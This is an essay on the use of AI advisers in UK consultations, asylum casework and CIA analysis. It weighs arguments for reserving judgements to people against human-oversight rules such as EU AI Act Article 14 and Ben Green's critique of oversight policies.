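# Limits on AI advice in legislation, rights-sensitive decisions and national security analysis

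## Where AI advice enters public decisions

Legislatures, courts, immigration offices, intelligence agencies and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions that people then make. An AI system used this way is an AI adviser. Its output informs a person or body with the legal power to decide. The output may be a summary, a draft, a score, a forecast or a recommendation, and it counts as advice as long as the decider is free to reject it and able to assess it. The decision is the separate act that changes someone's legal position, makes a rule or commits the state to a course of action. Much of the disagreement about AI in government is about how well advice and decisions are kept separate in everyday practice, and whether some judgements should stay with people even where they are.

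### A consultation, an asylum claim and an intelligence assessment

In February 2025 a commission reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales opened a public call for evidence. A minister told the UK Parliament in a statement that the commission's recommendations would "shape further legislation". The call drew more than 50,000 responses by the time it closed in April, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*. Officials used Consult, an AI tool built inside government, to sort the responses into themes. This took around two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the result, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* Policy staff then used the themes to draw up recommendations. They also reviewed stakeholders' responses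 by hand, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, so the AI sorting presumably mattered most for the other responses.

A caseworker at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides whether a person gets asylum, and the transcript of that person's interview can run to 50 pages or more. One AI tool now gives the caseworker a short summary of the transcript, and another finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. The summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to the minister Norris's parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026), and caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they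 decide.

Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) usually open an assessment with its "key judgments", the few conclusions that a busy reader will remember. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" inside its analytic software would help draft those judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. He added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but settling the wording of a key judgment is a good part of that thinking. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reported his remark that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement. By September the agency was giving officers advanced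 models, Ellis said in MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

### Language models and scoring tools

Most of this advice comes from two rather different technologies. The first, the large language model (LLM), is an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from the fragments before it, then train it further to give useful answers. The same model can summarise a transcript and draft a legal note. Its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, which is a problem for anyone used to judging a junior colleague's work partly by how well it reads.

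A scoring tool is much narrower. It takes a fixed list of facts about a new case and returns a number, typically an estimate of how likely some event is, using a model that statisticians have fitted to past cases with known outcomes. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) cites the example of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which developed predictive models of this kind to support the screening of calls to its child-maltreatment hotline. A score is easier to test than a summary because an agency can wait and see whether the predicted event happens, although the agency's own intervention may change the outcome. No comparable event can prove a summary of an asylum interview right, so someone has to reread the interview and judge what mattered in it.

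Language models are a form of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged". As of February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. These systems improve quickly, so examples of particular failures soon go out of date. A more lasting difficulty for officials is that good work on one task is weak evidence of how well a system will do the next, even when the two tasks look alike to a person.

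### Six stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It has four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Public decisions rely on documents, so six stages fit them better: finding material, summarising it, drafting, scoring, recommending and carrying out the decision. A decision may skip some of these stages or go through them in a different order.

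Finding means selecting what a person will see from more material than anyone can read. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that the US National Security Agency automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. The Home Office's policy search is a small tool of the same kind.

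Summarising condenses what the search has found, which always means choosing what to leave out. Besides Consult and the asylum tool, Stokel-Walker describes the Italian Senate's use of AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibustering, so that staff can compare the substance faster. Choosing what to leave out takes more judgment with an account of persecution than with amendments, where it may be nearly mechanical.

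Officials can use AI to draft text that they may then sign or amend. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's laws, has tested AI first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. In the United States, a Department of Transportation lawyer has described plans to use Google's Gemini model to draft supporting text for new regulations. People may rely on a bill's explanatory notes without ever reading its clauses, so the notes matter even though they seem less important.

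Scoring attaches a number or category to a case, as the hotline model does, while recommending names an action or a short list of actions. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 whose job was to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff presents to a commander. A score is close to a recommendation when an agency usually acts on cases that score above a certain number.

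Carrying out is the last stage. The system itself sends the refusal letter, stops the payment or issues the order.

Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale to describe how much the machine does at each stage and how much permission it needs. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the machine lays out every option, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person afterwards, until at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. A single system can combine levels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of software that carries out, entirely on its own, an action the user has chosen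 (level 10) and then only suggests an insight from the data (level 4).

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) extends this into twenty types of arrangement. In ten of them a person decides and an AI system contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed. Discussions of AI advice can easily overlook the second group. A caseworker who enters the facts and accepts whatever the system produces may belong in that group, even though she signs the letter.

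### Which stages people call advice

Everyone would call a recommendation advice, and most people would say the same of a score, but nobody would call carrying out a decision advice. People disagree about finding, summarising and drafting, which governments tend to describe in more modest terms. Ian Murray, the UK's digital government minister, said that Consult was taking on "the basic admin". The Home Office uses the word "aid" for its asylum tools, which critics dispute. The announcement of a SOAS seminar for policymakers, lawyers and human rights defenders, *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, cites research and early legal analysis suggesting that this framing understates the tools' effect on claimants.

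Ministers have never read 50,000 letters themselves. Before the AI tool Consult, departments often paid outside consultants up to £100,000 per consultation to spend months sorting responses, according to the government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Delegating the reading is therefore not new, and if a consultant's spreadsheet counted as clerical work, perhaps the themes the AI identifies should too.

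But the consultant's spreadsheet was also advice. A decider can weigh only what reaches her, and the sorting determines much of what does. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use a tool like Consult for consequential decisions, its method of filtering becomes part of the system that decides. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point a quarter of a century earlier, when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The wider usage of "advice" is therefore better, and all five stages before a decision is carried out can produce it. Whether a particular summary has much influence needs to be investigated, whatever the department calls it.

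Some AI outputs are advice to the person who receives them but completed decisions for the agency that sends them. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated intelligence products now go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Such a product is advice to the policymaker, who may ignore it, but part of the agency's job is to decide what to tell her, and AI has largely done that part.

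### Human oversight and two ways of getting it wrong

Human oversight requires that a person can understand, check and overrule an AI system's output. Officials often call this keeping a "human in the loop", the phrase Norris used for the asylum tool. The ability to overrule is the easiest part to provide, since it takes only a rule or a button. Checking is harder. The pilot version of the asylum summary did not cite the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source.

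Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an AI summary leaves out an applicant's mention of a month in detention. A caseworker relying on it might write that he was never detained, which is the first kind of mistake. Or she might never ask about detention, which is the second kind and leaves far less trace in the file.

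Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's correct advice, as when an analyst dismisses a sound warning because software produced it. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, so counting how often people and machines agree doesn't reveal either failure. A caseworker who accepts nearly everything from a nearly perfect tool may be checking carefully or not at all.

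### What the three settings share, and where they differ

In lawmaking, decisions about rights and security analysis, AI advises people who exercise state power. Someone who dislikes one bank's lending software can try another bank, but an asylum applicant cannot choose an alternative to the Home Office. These decisions also involve contested values. Informed people disagree about how much weight to give a thousand identical objections, how much benefit of the doubt to give a frightened witness and how faint a threat deserves a warning, and a better forecast would not end the disagreement. Errors are hard to reverse, too. Parliament can repeal a bad law, but only after people have lived under it. A successful appeal does little for someone already returned to the place they fled, and a military strike based on a mistaken assessment cannot be undone.

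All three areas are also coming to depend on a few suppliers. The UK government has stopped developing Redbox, its own assistant for summarising and drafting, now that technology companies supply similar tools in software that officials already have. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker she worries that an outage, a sudden change of model or pressure from a vendor could change decisions. Ellis raised a similar concern, saying that "the whims of a single company" must not limit what the CIA does with AI. He named no company, but Defense One reported the remark alongside the US government's dispute with Anthropic, an AI developer that had refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

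The differences matter at least as much for deciding where limits belong.

| | Lawmaking | Rights-sensitive decisions | National security analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the result binds | Everyone under the law | One person | Nobody directly, though the state may act on it |
| Who decides | A legislature or minister, often several steps after the AI output | Usually the official or judge who reads the output | A political leader or commander, who may never see the output |
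| Who can inspect the reasoning | The public, at least for bills and debates | The person affected and any appeal body, in part | Officials with security clearance |
| How errors tend to surface | Criticism, litigation, later amendment | Complaint or appeal | Events, sometimes years later |

Rights-sensitive decisions, in the middle column, concern a single person's liberty, legal status, benefits or other protected rights. Advice is closest to the decision here, because the person who reads the summary is usually the one who decides. In intelligence work, there are more steps between the two. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret it for them. An AI tool used by an analyst is therefore an adviser to an adviser.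 The president, who receives the resulting analysis, has no practical way to review the raw material, and secrecy prevents most outsiders from doing so for him.

Security analysts also have opponents who want them to be wrong. In November 2026, reports emerged of an intrusion into an unclassified system that CIA analysts use for research on public sources. It remains unclear who the attackers were and exactly how they got in, but experts warned that a record of analysts' searches could show a rival which subjects they are studying, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. An attacker who could also alter the answers analysts receive would do more damage.

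Lawmaking is also vulnerable to manipulation because anyone can respond to a consultation. Stokel-Walker warns that foreign states could flood one with plausible, machine-written submissions. Such manipulation is easier to notice in a published consultation, which other people can read, than in a poisoned intelligence assessment, which only a handful of people see.

### Three positions

Opinion on these uses falls roughly into three camps. The first holds that people should make some judgements themselves, however accurate machines become, and that AI advice on them should be excluded or restricted. The second would allow AI advice on almost any question, as long as an identifiable person understands it, makes the decision and answers for it. The third would use AI advice widely, arguing that unaided officials are slow and make mistakes, and that rejecting good advice also harms people.

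Officials rarely keep to one of these positions. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, told an industry audience in June 2026 that "only people can decide which path to follow", which fits the second position and could be stretched to fit the first. He also said in the same speech that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

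## The case for reserving some judgements to people

The first of these positions depends on the idea of a reserved judgement, one that people must form themselves even if AI advisers become more accurate than officials. A more familiar defence of human deciders is that experienced people notice disastrous mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this defence plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin" as the technology improves. A lasting defence therefore has to rest on something other than better results.

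The case for reserving some judgements to people rests on four arguments, which appeal to democratic authorship, equality between the judge and the person judged, the difference between judgement and calculation, and the irreversibility of some choices. The same objection applies to all four. Ministers, judges and presidents already depend on aides, clerks and briefers who read for them, draft for them and tell them what to do, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their decisions someone else's. If human aides may do all this, it is unclear why a more accurate AI may not.

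### Laws and the people who vote on them

The argument from democratic authorship has two premises.

1. A law binds people who disagree with it. Part of its claim on them is that representatives debated it in public, voted on it and can lose their seats over it.
2. An AI system holds no seat, and voters cannot remove it.

Conclusion: a legislature may not let an AI system settle the content of a law, even if the system would write better laws.

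Under the non-delegation principle, which most constitutional systems share in some form, a parliament may not transfer its lawmaking function to anyone else. Bresciani and Palmirani (2024), in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, give two reasons for the principle. It protects the legitimacy that laws gain from an open procedure in which minorities take part, and it prevents too much power from accumulating elsewhere, usually in the executive. Both reasons apply when an AI system decides the content of a law. The system's unelected developers would also gain some of parliament's power. Bresciani and Palmirani consider full delegation to AI clearly unconstitutional, but also mostly theoretical.

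"Dynamic rules" are a more realistic case. A legislature sets the criteria, and a system applies them to incoming data and changes the rule without going back to the legislature. It might use average market rates to recalculate the maximum interest rate lenders may charge, or adjust a road's speed limit to the traffic and weather. Bresciani and Palmirani see three dangers. If the criteria are vague, the system ends up making policy. If nobody can check its analysis of the facts, courts cannot review the result. And if the rule keeps changing, people may not know what it requires of them. The interest cap looks fairly safe on all three counts, since a statistics office could repeat the averaging. An instruction to set "safe" speed limits does not, because the system would have to decide how much delay is worth one fewer crash, and voters elect representatives to settle that kind of question.

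The same scholars extend their objection to procedural decisions, such as which committee gets a bill or whether an amendment is admissible. An automated system might apply parliament's rules more fairly than the majority does, which would help smaller parties. But voters would find it harder to tell whom to blame, and members would lose opportunities to obstruct, which the scholars regard as a normal part of democratic conflict. This is a useful test of whether someone really holds the first position, because the objection still applies even though the machine may do the job better.

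Members of parliament seldom write the bills they vote on. Officials draft and translate for them, and outside experts testify on matters that most members could not check. Some critics warn that algorithms, like experts, push democracies towards rule by whoever knows best. Bresciani and Palmirani reply that the comparison can also be used to defend algorithms, since no constitutional democracy has banned experts from its parliament. Courts sometimes require legislators to take account of the science, as Italy's Constitutional Court did on compulsory Covid-19 vaccination and Germany's did on climate change. Members often cannot follow an expert's reasoning, so anyone who objects in principle to AI advice because it is opaque should object to expert advice too.

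In their view, the comparison fails for "enhancing" AI, which performs tasks beyond human ability, such as extracting patterns from huge datasets. Other specialists can publicly dispute an expert's opinion, and parliament can debate their arguments. If no person can retrace an AI's finding, members can only accept or reject it whole, which the authors liken to accepting a religious truth. They recommend special caution and more research on explaining AI results, but not a complete ban.

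They are probably right that members need to be able to contest advice, but they may underestimate how often members can. Researchers can test a pattern on new data, or run a rival system over the same material, without following the original computation. Some large-scale AI work is also ordinary work done quickly. A member who doubted the themes that Consult had found, for example, could ask staff to sort a sample of the responses by hand. The comparison with aides therefore seems to refute the case for a general ban on AI assistance in lawmaking, but not the case for the ban on delegation, because aides cannot pass laws either.

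### A judge who could stand trial

Lawmakers answer to a whole electorate, while a defendant or an asylum applicant faces one official or a small panel. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on the relationship between the two sides. They call their ideal "role-reversibility". In a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, so that in some meaningful sense the judge and the judged could change places. A judge in that position can look at a defendant and think "there but for the grace of God". Applied to hearings, the argument goes like this:

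1. The state owes the person it judges a hearing, and reasons, from an equal.
2. An equal, in this sense, is someone who could have been the one on trial.
3. An AI system cannot go to prison or face deportation.

Conclusion: an AI system may not judge people, however accurate it is.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's main example is the criminal jury, although they concede that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, the reason juries came into existence. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they connect the idea with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A programmer could build a system that shortens some sentences, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably call this a lenient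 rule and say that mercy needs someone who has the power to punish, recognises herself in the offender and holds back.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If judges are subject to the law so that they will be careful with it, a reliably careful system would not need to be subject to it, much as a driverless car does not need to fear a crash to drive safely. The dispute turns on whether being subject to the law is a way of getting good judgments or part of what it means for equals to govern each other. If it is the latter, no improvement in AI judges would make up for its absence.

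Another difficulty is that the roles are often not very reversible even between people. A British caseworker will almost certainly never claim asylum, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to be tried for benefit fraud. Role-reversibility requires only that people could change places in a "meaningful sense", not that they have an equal chance of doing so. But the weaker that sense becomes, the less it distinguishes an official from a machine. The argument is most convincing for a jury drawn from the defendant's own community. It is less convincing when a state judges foreigners, who tend to have fewer other protections.

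Comparing AI with human aides leads to a different result for judging than for lawmaking. A clerk who drafts a judge's opinion could end up on trial like anyone else, so a judge with clerks still offers the defendant a hearing among equals. An artificial clerk would not be an equal in this sense. But role-reversibility applies to the people who decide, and judges already rely on things that could never stand trial, such as blood-alcohol readings. A judge who reads an AI recommendation and then makes up her own mind is still as subject to the law as she was before. The argument therefore rules out AI judges, as some courts' policies already do, and also human judges who sign an AI's recommendation without judging the case themselves.

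Mercy is a reason to go slightly further in reserving judgements to people. It often depends on details that make no legal difference, such as who was waiting at home for the defendant, and a summary of the legally relevant facts tends to leave them out.

### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through ELIZA, a program he developed in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and turning their own words into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks". Even a correct decision, he wrote, would rest on "bases no human being should be willing to accept"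 (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

His argument can be reconstructed as follows.

1. What an intelligence understands depends on how it learned about the world, and a computer necessarily learns differently from a person.
2. However powerful it becomes, its intelligence will therefore remain alien to some human affairs.
3. In those affairs, which include judging people, a correct answer is not enough. It must also rest on grounds that people can accept.

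Conclusion: people should keep those decisions, even where a computer would often be right.

This argument does not imply that computers are stupid. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took *Computer Power and Human Reason* to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that he had written the opposite, that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, he distinguishes deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgement and leaves room for emotion. A judge passing sentence is choosing in this sense.

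The first premise has held up least well. ELIZA followed a short script, while today's language models learn from text that includes a great deal about guilt, fear and forgiveness. They are probably less alien to human affairs than anything Weizenbaum had seen, though training on text about grief is different from grieving. Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, has said that AI "is of us, but not actually us", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges but It Can't Replace Them Yet*.

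McCarthy challenged the third premise by asking what objection there could be to a machine therapist that cured its patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that he feared patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. The second point, which he presented as a belief, is partly a psychological prediction that evidence could overturn.

He offered a better reason for courts and immigration offices in 1972, in another passage that Berry quotes. He wrote that no person is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis for challenging it. An applicant cannot argue with a score that no one will defend the way they could argue with an official's reasons. A language model can generate reasons on request, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. An official who understood the advice and defended it in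 her own words would largely answer this objection, so the objection supports the second position at least as well as the first.

Unlike the other writers here, Weizenbaum was suspicious of human advisers too. He told McCarthy that people do not need "expert" guidance on moral questions. He also borrowed the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of human policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". His complaint applies just as much to a minister who lets an economist's estimate settle a moral question as to one who lets a language model settle it. The comparison with aides therefore shows a weakness in his argument as a case for reserving decisions to people, since a person in charge may calculate too, but it does not show that he contradicted himself.

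### Choices that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility concerns decisions such as a military strike or the removal of someone to a country where they may face torture.

1. Officials can correct a mistake in a reversible decision. In an irreversible one, they have to be right the first time.
2. Being right may depend on noticing that a situation is unlike earlier ones, and on understanding what people stand to lose.
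3. An AI system can estimate losses, but it does not understand them as a person does and has nothing of its own to lose.

Conclusion: people should make irreversible choices.

But accuracy matters more when mistakes are permanent. If a machine made fewer fatal errors than a person, choosing the person would mean accepting extra deaths so that someone who understood death could make the decision. That is hard to defend unless this understanding also leads to better decisions.

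A more persuasive version of the argument is that nobody could know the machine was more accurate. Some irreversible choices are rare, and there is no long list of nuclear crises with known outcomes to test a system on. Others are common, but their results are hard to observe. A government often does not learn what happened to someone it deported, and it cannot see what would have happened if that person had stayed. Even a good record may not last. In remarks reported by Bloomberg Law, Forrest also warned about "model drift", in which a model built to fit human values changes in ways its developers find troubling.

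This version is less a matter of principle, because the missing evidence would refute it if someone produced it. There is also little evidence that presidents handle nuclear crises well, so preferring people by default requires a further reason. The most likely reason is that a person can be held accountable for the choice, which again brings the argument close to the second position.

Weizenbaum used irreversibility more broadly, to reject whole technologies. He proposed refusing any use of computers that had "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and gave automatic speech recognition as an example. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, finds this part of his argument weaker, and the example supports that view. Weizenbaum foresaw that governments would use speech recognition for snooping, but his rule would have denied deaf people live captions. Irreversibility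 seems a better reason to take care over individual acts than to reject a technology.

This argument can hardly justify requiring a president to establish the facts herself, since in a crisis she gets most of what she knows from briefers. It can justify reserving the decision to act, as some nuclear-armed states have pledged to do for the use of nuclear weapons. Human briefers understand what a strike would do to a city and can protest or resign, an advantage over AI advisers that is easy to overlook. An agency that replaced all of them with software would lose that check even if its reports became more accurate.

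### Recommendations, drafts and summaries

All four arguments exclude an AI system that makes the binding decision itself. Do they also exclude one that recommends, drafts or summarises?

Bresciani and Palmirani use a formal test to distinguish AI systems that make decisions from those that assist. A system makes decisions only if a legal rule authorises it to make binding ones without human intervention. Any other use is assistive, however much the person relies on it in practice, so the same language model can be either, depending on how a parliament uses it. The usual objection is that the distinction is meaningless because people tend to accept whatever a machine produces. Bresciani and Palmirani reply that this reasoning would make even software that finds typing errors a decision-maker, and that education can correct the tendency. They also argue that a member of parliament who chooses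 to follow an AI system unconditionally has made a political choice, as long as the law leaves her free to do otherwise.

The last reply works reasonably well in a parliament, where voters can punish a legislator for deferring to the system, but badly in a courtroom. A judge who follows the system every time has denied each defendant a hearing, even if she was free to disagree. The reply about education depends on how well training works, which needs to be tested by experiment. A formal test is therefore enough to identify unlawful delegation but not to protect a reserved judgement.

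None of these writers gives a full list of what AI may do before the decision, but their arguments seem to imply roughly the following.

| Argument | Recommendation | Draft | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic authorship | Allowed if members can contest it | Allowed if members can amend it | Allowed if staff can check it |
| Role-reversibility | Allowed if the judge still judges | Doubtful for the reasons given to the person | Doubtful where mercy matters |
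| Judgement against calculation | Excluded on moral questions | Doubtful where it supplies the moral reasoning | Allowed for facts |
| Irreversibility | Doubtful without a tested record | Allowed for routine text | Allowed if the decider can reach the sources |

Recommendations are the hardest kind of AI advice to reconcile with a judgement reserved to a person, because they supply the conclusion. One compromise is to let the decision-maker record her own view before she sees the recommendation. She would then have formed a judgement herself, although she might still abandon it too easily.

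The order also matters when a judge asks the system to draft a decision. A judge who has already decided the case is using the system much as she would use a secretary. If she reads the draft before deciding, she may adopt persuasive reasons for a conclusion she never reached on her own, and the defendant will receive an explanation that played no part in anyone's judgement.

Banning summaries would be the most protective rule but the least practical, because no minister could do her job if she had to read everything. It would also be odd to ban AI summaries but still allow a clerk's memo that nobody checks. In most cases, it is better to require decision-makers to read the evidence themselves when the person affected is entitled to have it considered. The Home Office already requires this of asylum caseworkers, though the rule probably reduces the time the summary tool can save.

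Bresciani and Palmirani argue that limits on a parliament's use of AI must come from the constitution or from parliament's own rules of procedure, because parliaments govern their internal affairs and ordinary legislation may not reach them. They also argue that, because legislative power must continue without interruption, a parliament has to be able to work when its AI systems fail, so it may not replace its human staff completely. Even a parliament that used AI for all its first drafts would have to keep people who could write a law without it.

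## The case for advice with a responsible human decider

Most governments that use AI in public decisions say it may advise as long as a named person decides and answers for the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for some purposes, but only with "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

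A benefits office needs rules to treat like cases alike, and discretion to respond to each person's circumstances. Green, a critic of policies that pair algorithmic advice with a human decider, describes them as an attempt to get accuracy and consistency from the algorithm and individual attention from the official.

A named decider also gives the person affected someone to question, and gives an appeal body reasons to examine. The comparison with human aides supports this position, because ministers have always answered for decisions they reached on other people's advice, though it is awkward for anyone who wants to reserve judgements to people. The position doesn't depend on a forecast of how good AI will become, since officials can accept more advice if the tools improve and are there to notice if an update makes one worse.

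All of this assumes that the person really does decide.

### What the decider needs

A human decider can take real responsibility for a decision only if they have the authority to refuse the AI's advice, the competence to judge it, access to the material behind it, enough time, and no penalty for disagreeing. The Home Office caseworker who reads an AI summary of an asylum interview is a good example for examining what each condition involves.

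Authority means she can depart from the summary without a manager's permission. It should also let her set the tool aside or ask the applicant more questions. Otherwise she can only choose among the answers the system allows.

Competence means knowing the law and the subject well enough to decide unaided, and knowing where the tool tends to fail. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep up the first kind of knowledge by doing work that the AI now does. A caseworker who has read transcripts for ten years will probably notice an odd summary, but a successor who learned the job from summaries may not. An agency could therefore meet the competence condition when a tool arrives and fail it five years later without changing its rules. Having staff handle some cases without the tool would help, though it would take up some of the time the tool saves.

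Access means having the transcript itself and a quick way to get from a line of the summary to the passage behind it. An AI-generated explanation is no substitute, because it may leave out the same things as the summary. In intelligence work, the analysts who brief the president must have this access.

Human oversight fails most easily when reviewers have too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a similar point from Green, that the people who oversee systems like Gmail's spam protection are "on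 a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If an agency buys a tool to save time and raises its targets before anyone knows how long checking takes, those targets will limit how much checking reviewers can do.

A penalty for disagreeing can be informal. If the caseworker must write a justification only when she rejects the advice, agreeing is less work. It is also safer, because she can share the blame for a mistake only if she followed the system's advice. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* lists harmful incentives and lack of competence as possible reasons why overseers are unreliable.

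Meeting only four of the five conditions is not much use. For example, a caseworker with full authority, long experience and the whole transcript still can't judge a summary of 50 pages in four minutes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal version of the position is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use. These systems include many tools for policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable overseers to do "as appropriate and proportionate": understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it runs, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

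The European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest but did not change the wording of Article 14, which covers some of the five conditions better than others.

| Condition | What Article 14 provides | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Yes, as a feature of the system |
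| Competence to judge | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Yes for the tool, no for the subject |
| Access to the material | A mention of "interpretation tools and methods" | Partial, with nothing on source documents |
| Enough time | Nothing | None |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing | None |

The gaps exist largely because the article addresses the company that builds the system. That company can add an override button, but it can't set a caseworker's quota or stop her manager from marking her down for pressing it. Article 26(2), however, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might read "support" as including time, but the word doesn't guarantee that.

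*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties between providers and deployers. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance, and that the requirement to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. Awareness is also a modest goal, because an official who understands automation bias may still have too many cases to check each one carefully.

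Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

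The overseer in Article 14 is also not quite the named decider whom governments describe. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person without whom no decision can be made from one who monitors a running system and can step in, and it puts human oversight under the Act in the second category. On this reading, a system could decide most cases by itself and still comply with Article 14. The paper argues that a vigilant monitor may protect people better than someone who takes part in every decision only as a formality. That may well be true, but a system that decides unless someone intervenes is no longer giving advice.

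### Green's objection and his alternative

Green's objection is that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them.

1. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the rules expect of them, such as noticing a mistaken prediction.
2. A rule requiring oversight nevertheless makes a tool look safe enough to use.

Conclusion: the rule legitimises flawed tools that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

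If critics find that a court's risk scores are biased, the court can answer that a judge always makes the final decision. The scores stay in use, and if they lead to harm, the judge is a more obvious target for blame than the vendor or the officials who bought the software. Green calls this a "regulatory loophole" that provides "a false sense of security".

He also noticed that the policies appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either. When they cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually express reservations, especially about over-reliance. Some policymakers apparently knew about over-reliance and required oversight anyway.

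Green wrote in 2022, largely about scoring tools, so the experiments behind his first premise need checking against newer systems. His second premise applies more clearly to them, because officials can use a human signature to defend a language model as easily as a risk score.

His alternative, "institutional oversight", still allows algorithms and human overseers. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision, respects fundamental rights and is trustworthy. The agency would also need evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm failed on any of these points, adding an overseer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after the proposal had passed a democratic review.

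Under this scheme, the Home Office would have to show that caseworkers notice when a summary leaves out something important. This is harder than showing that the summaries save time, but it is much closer to what an applicant would want to know.

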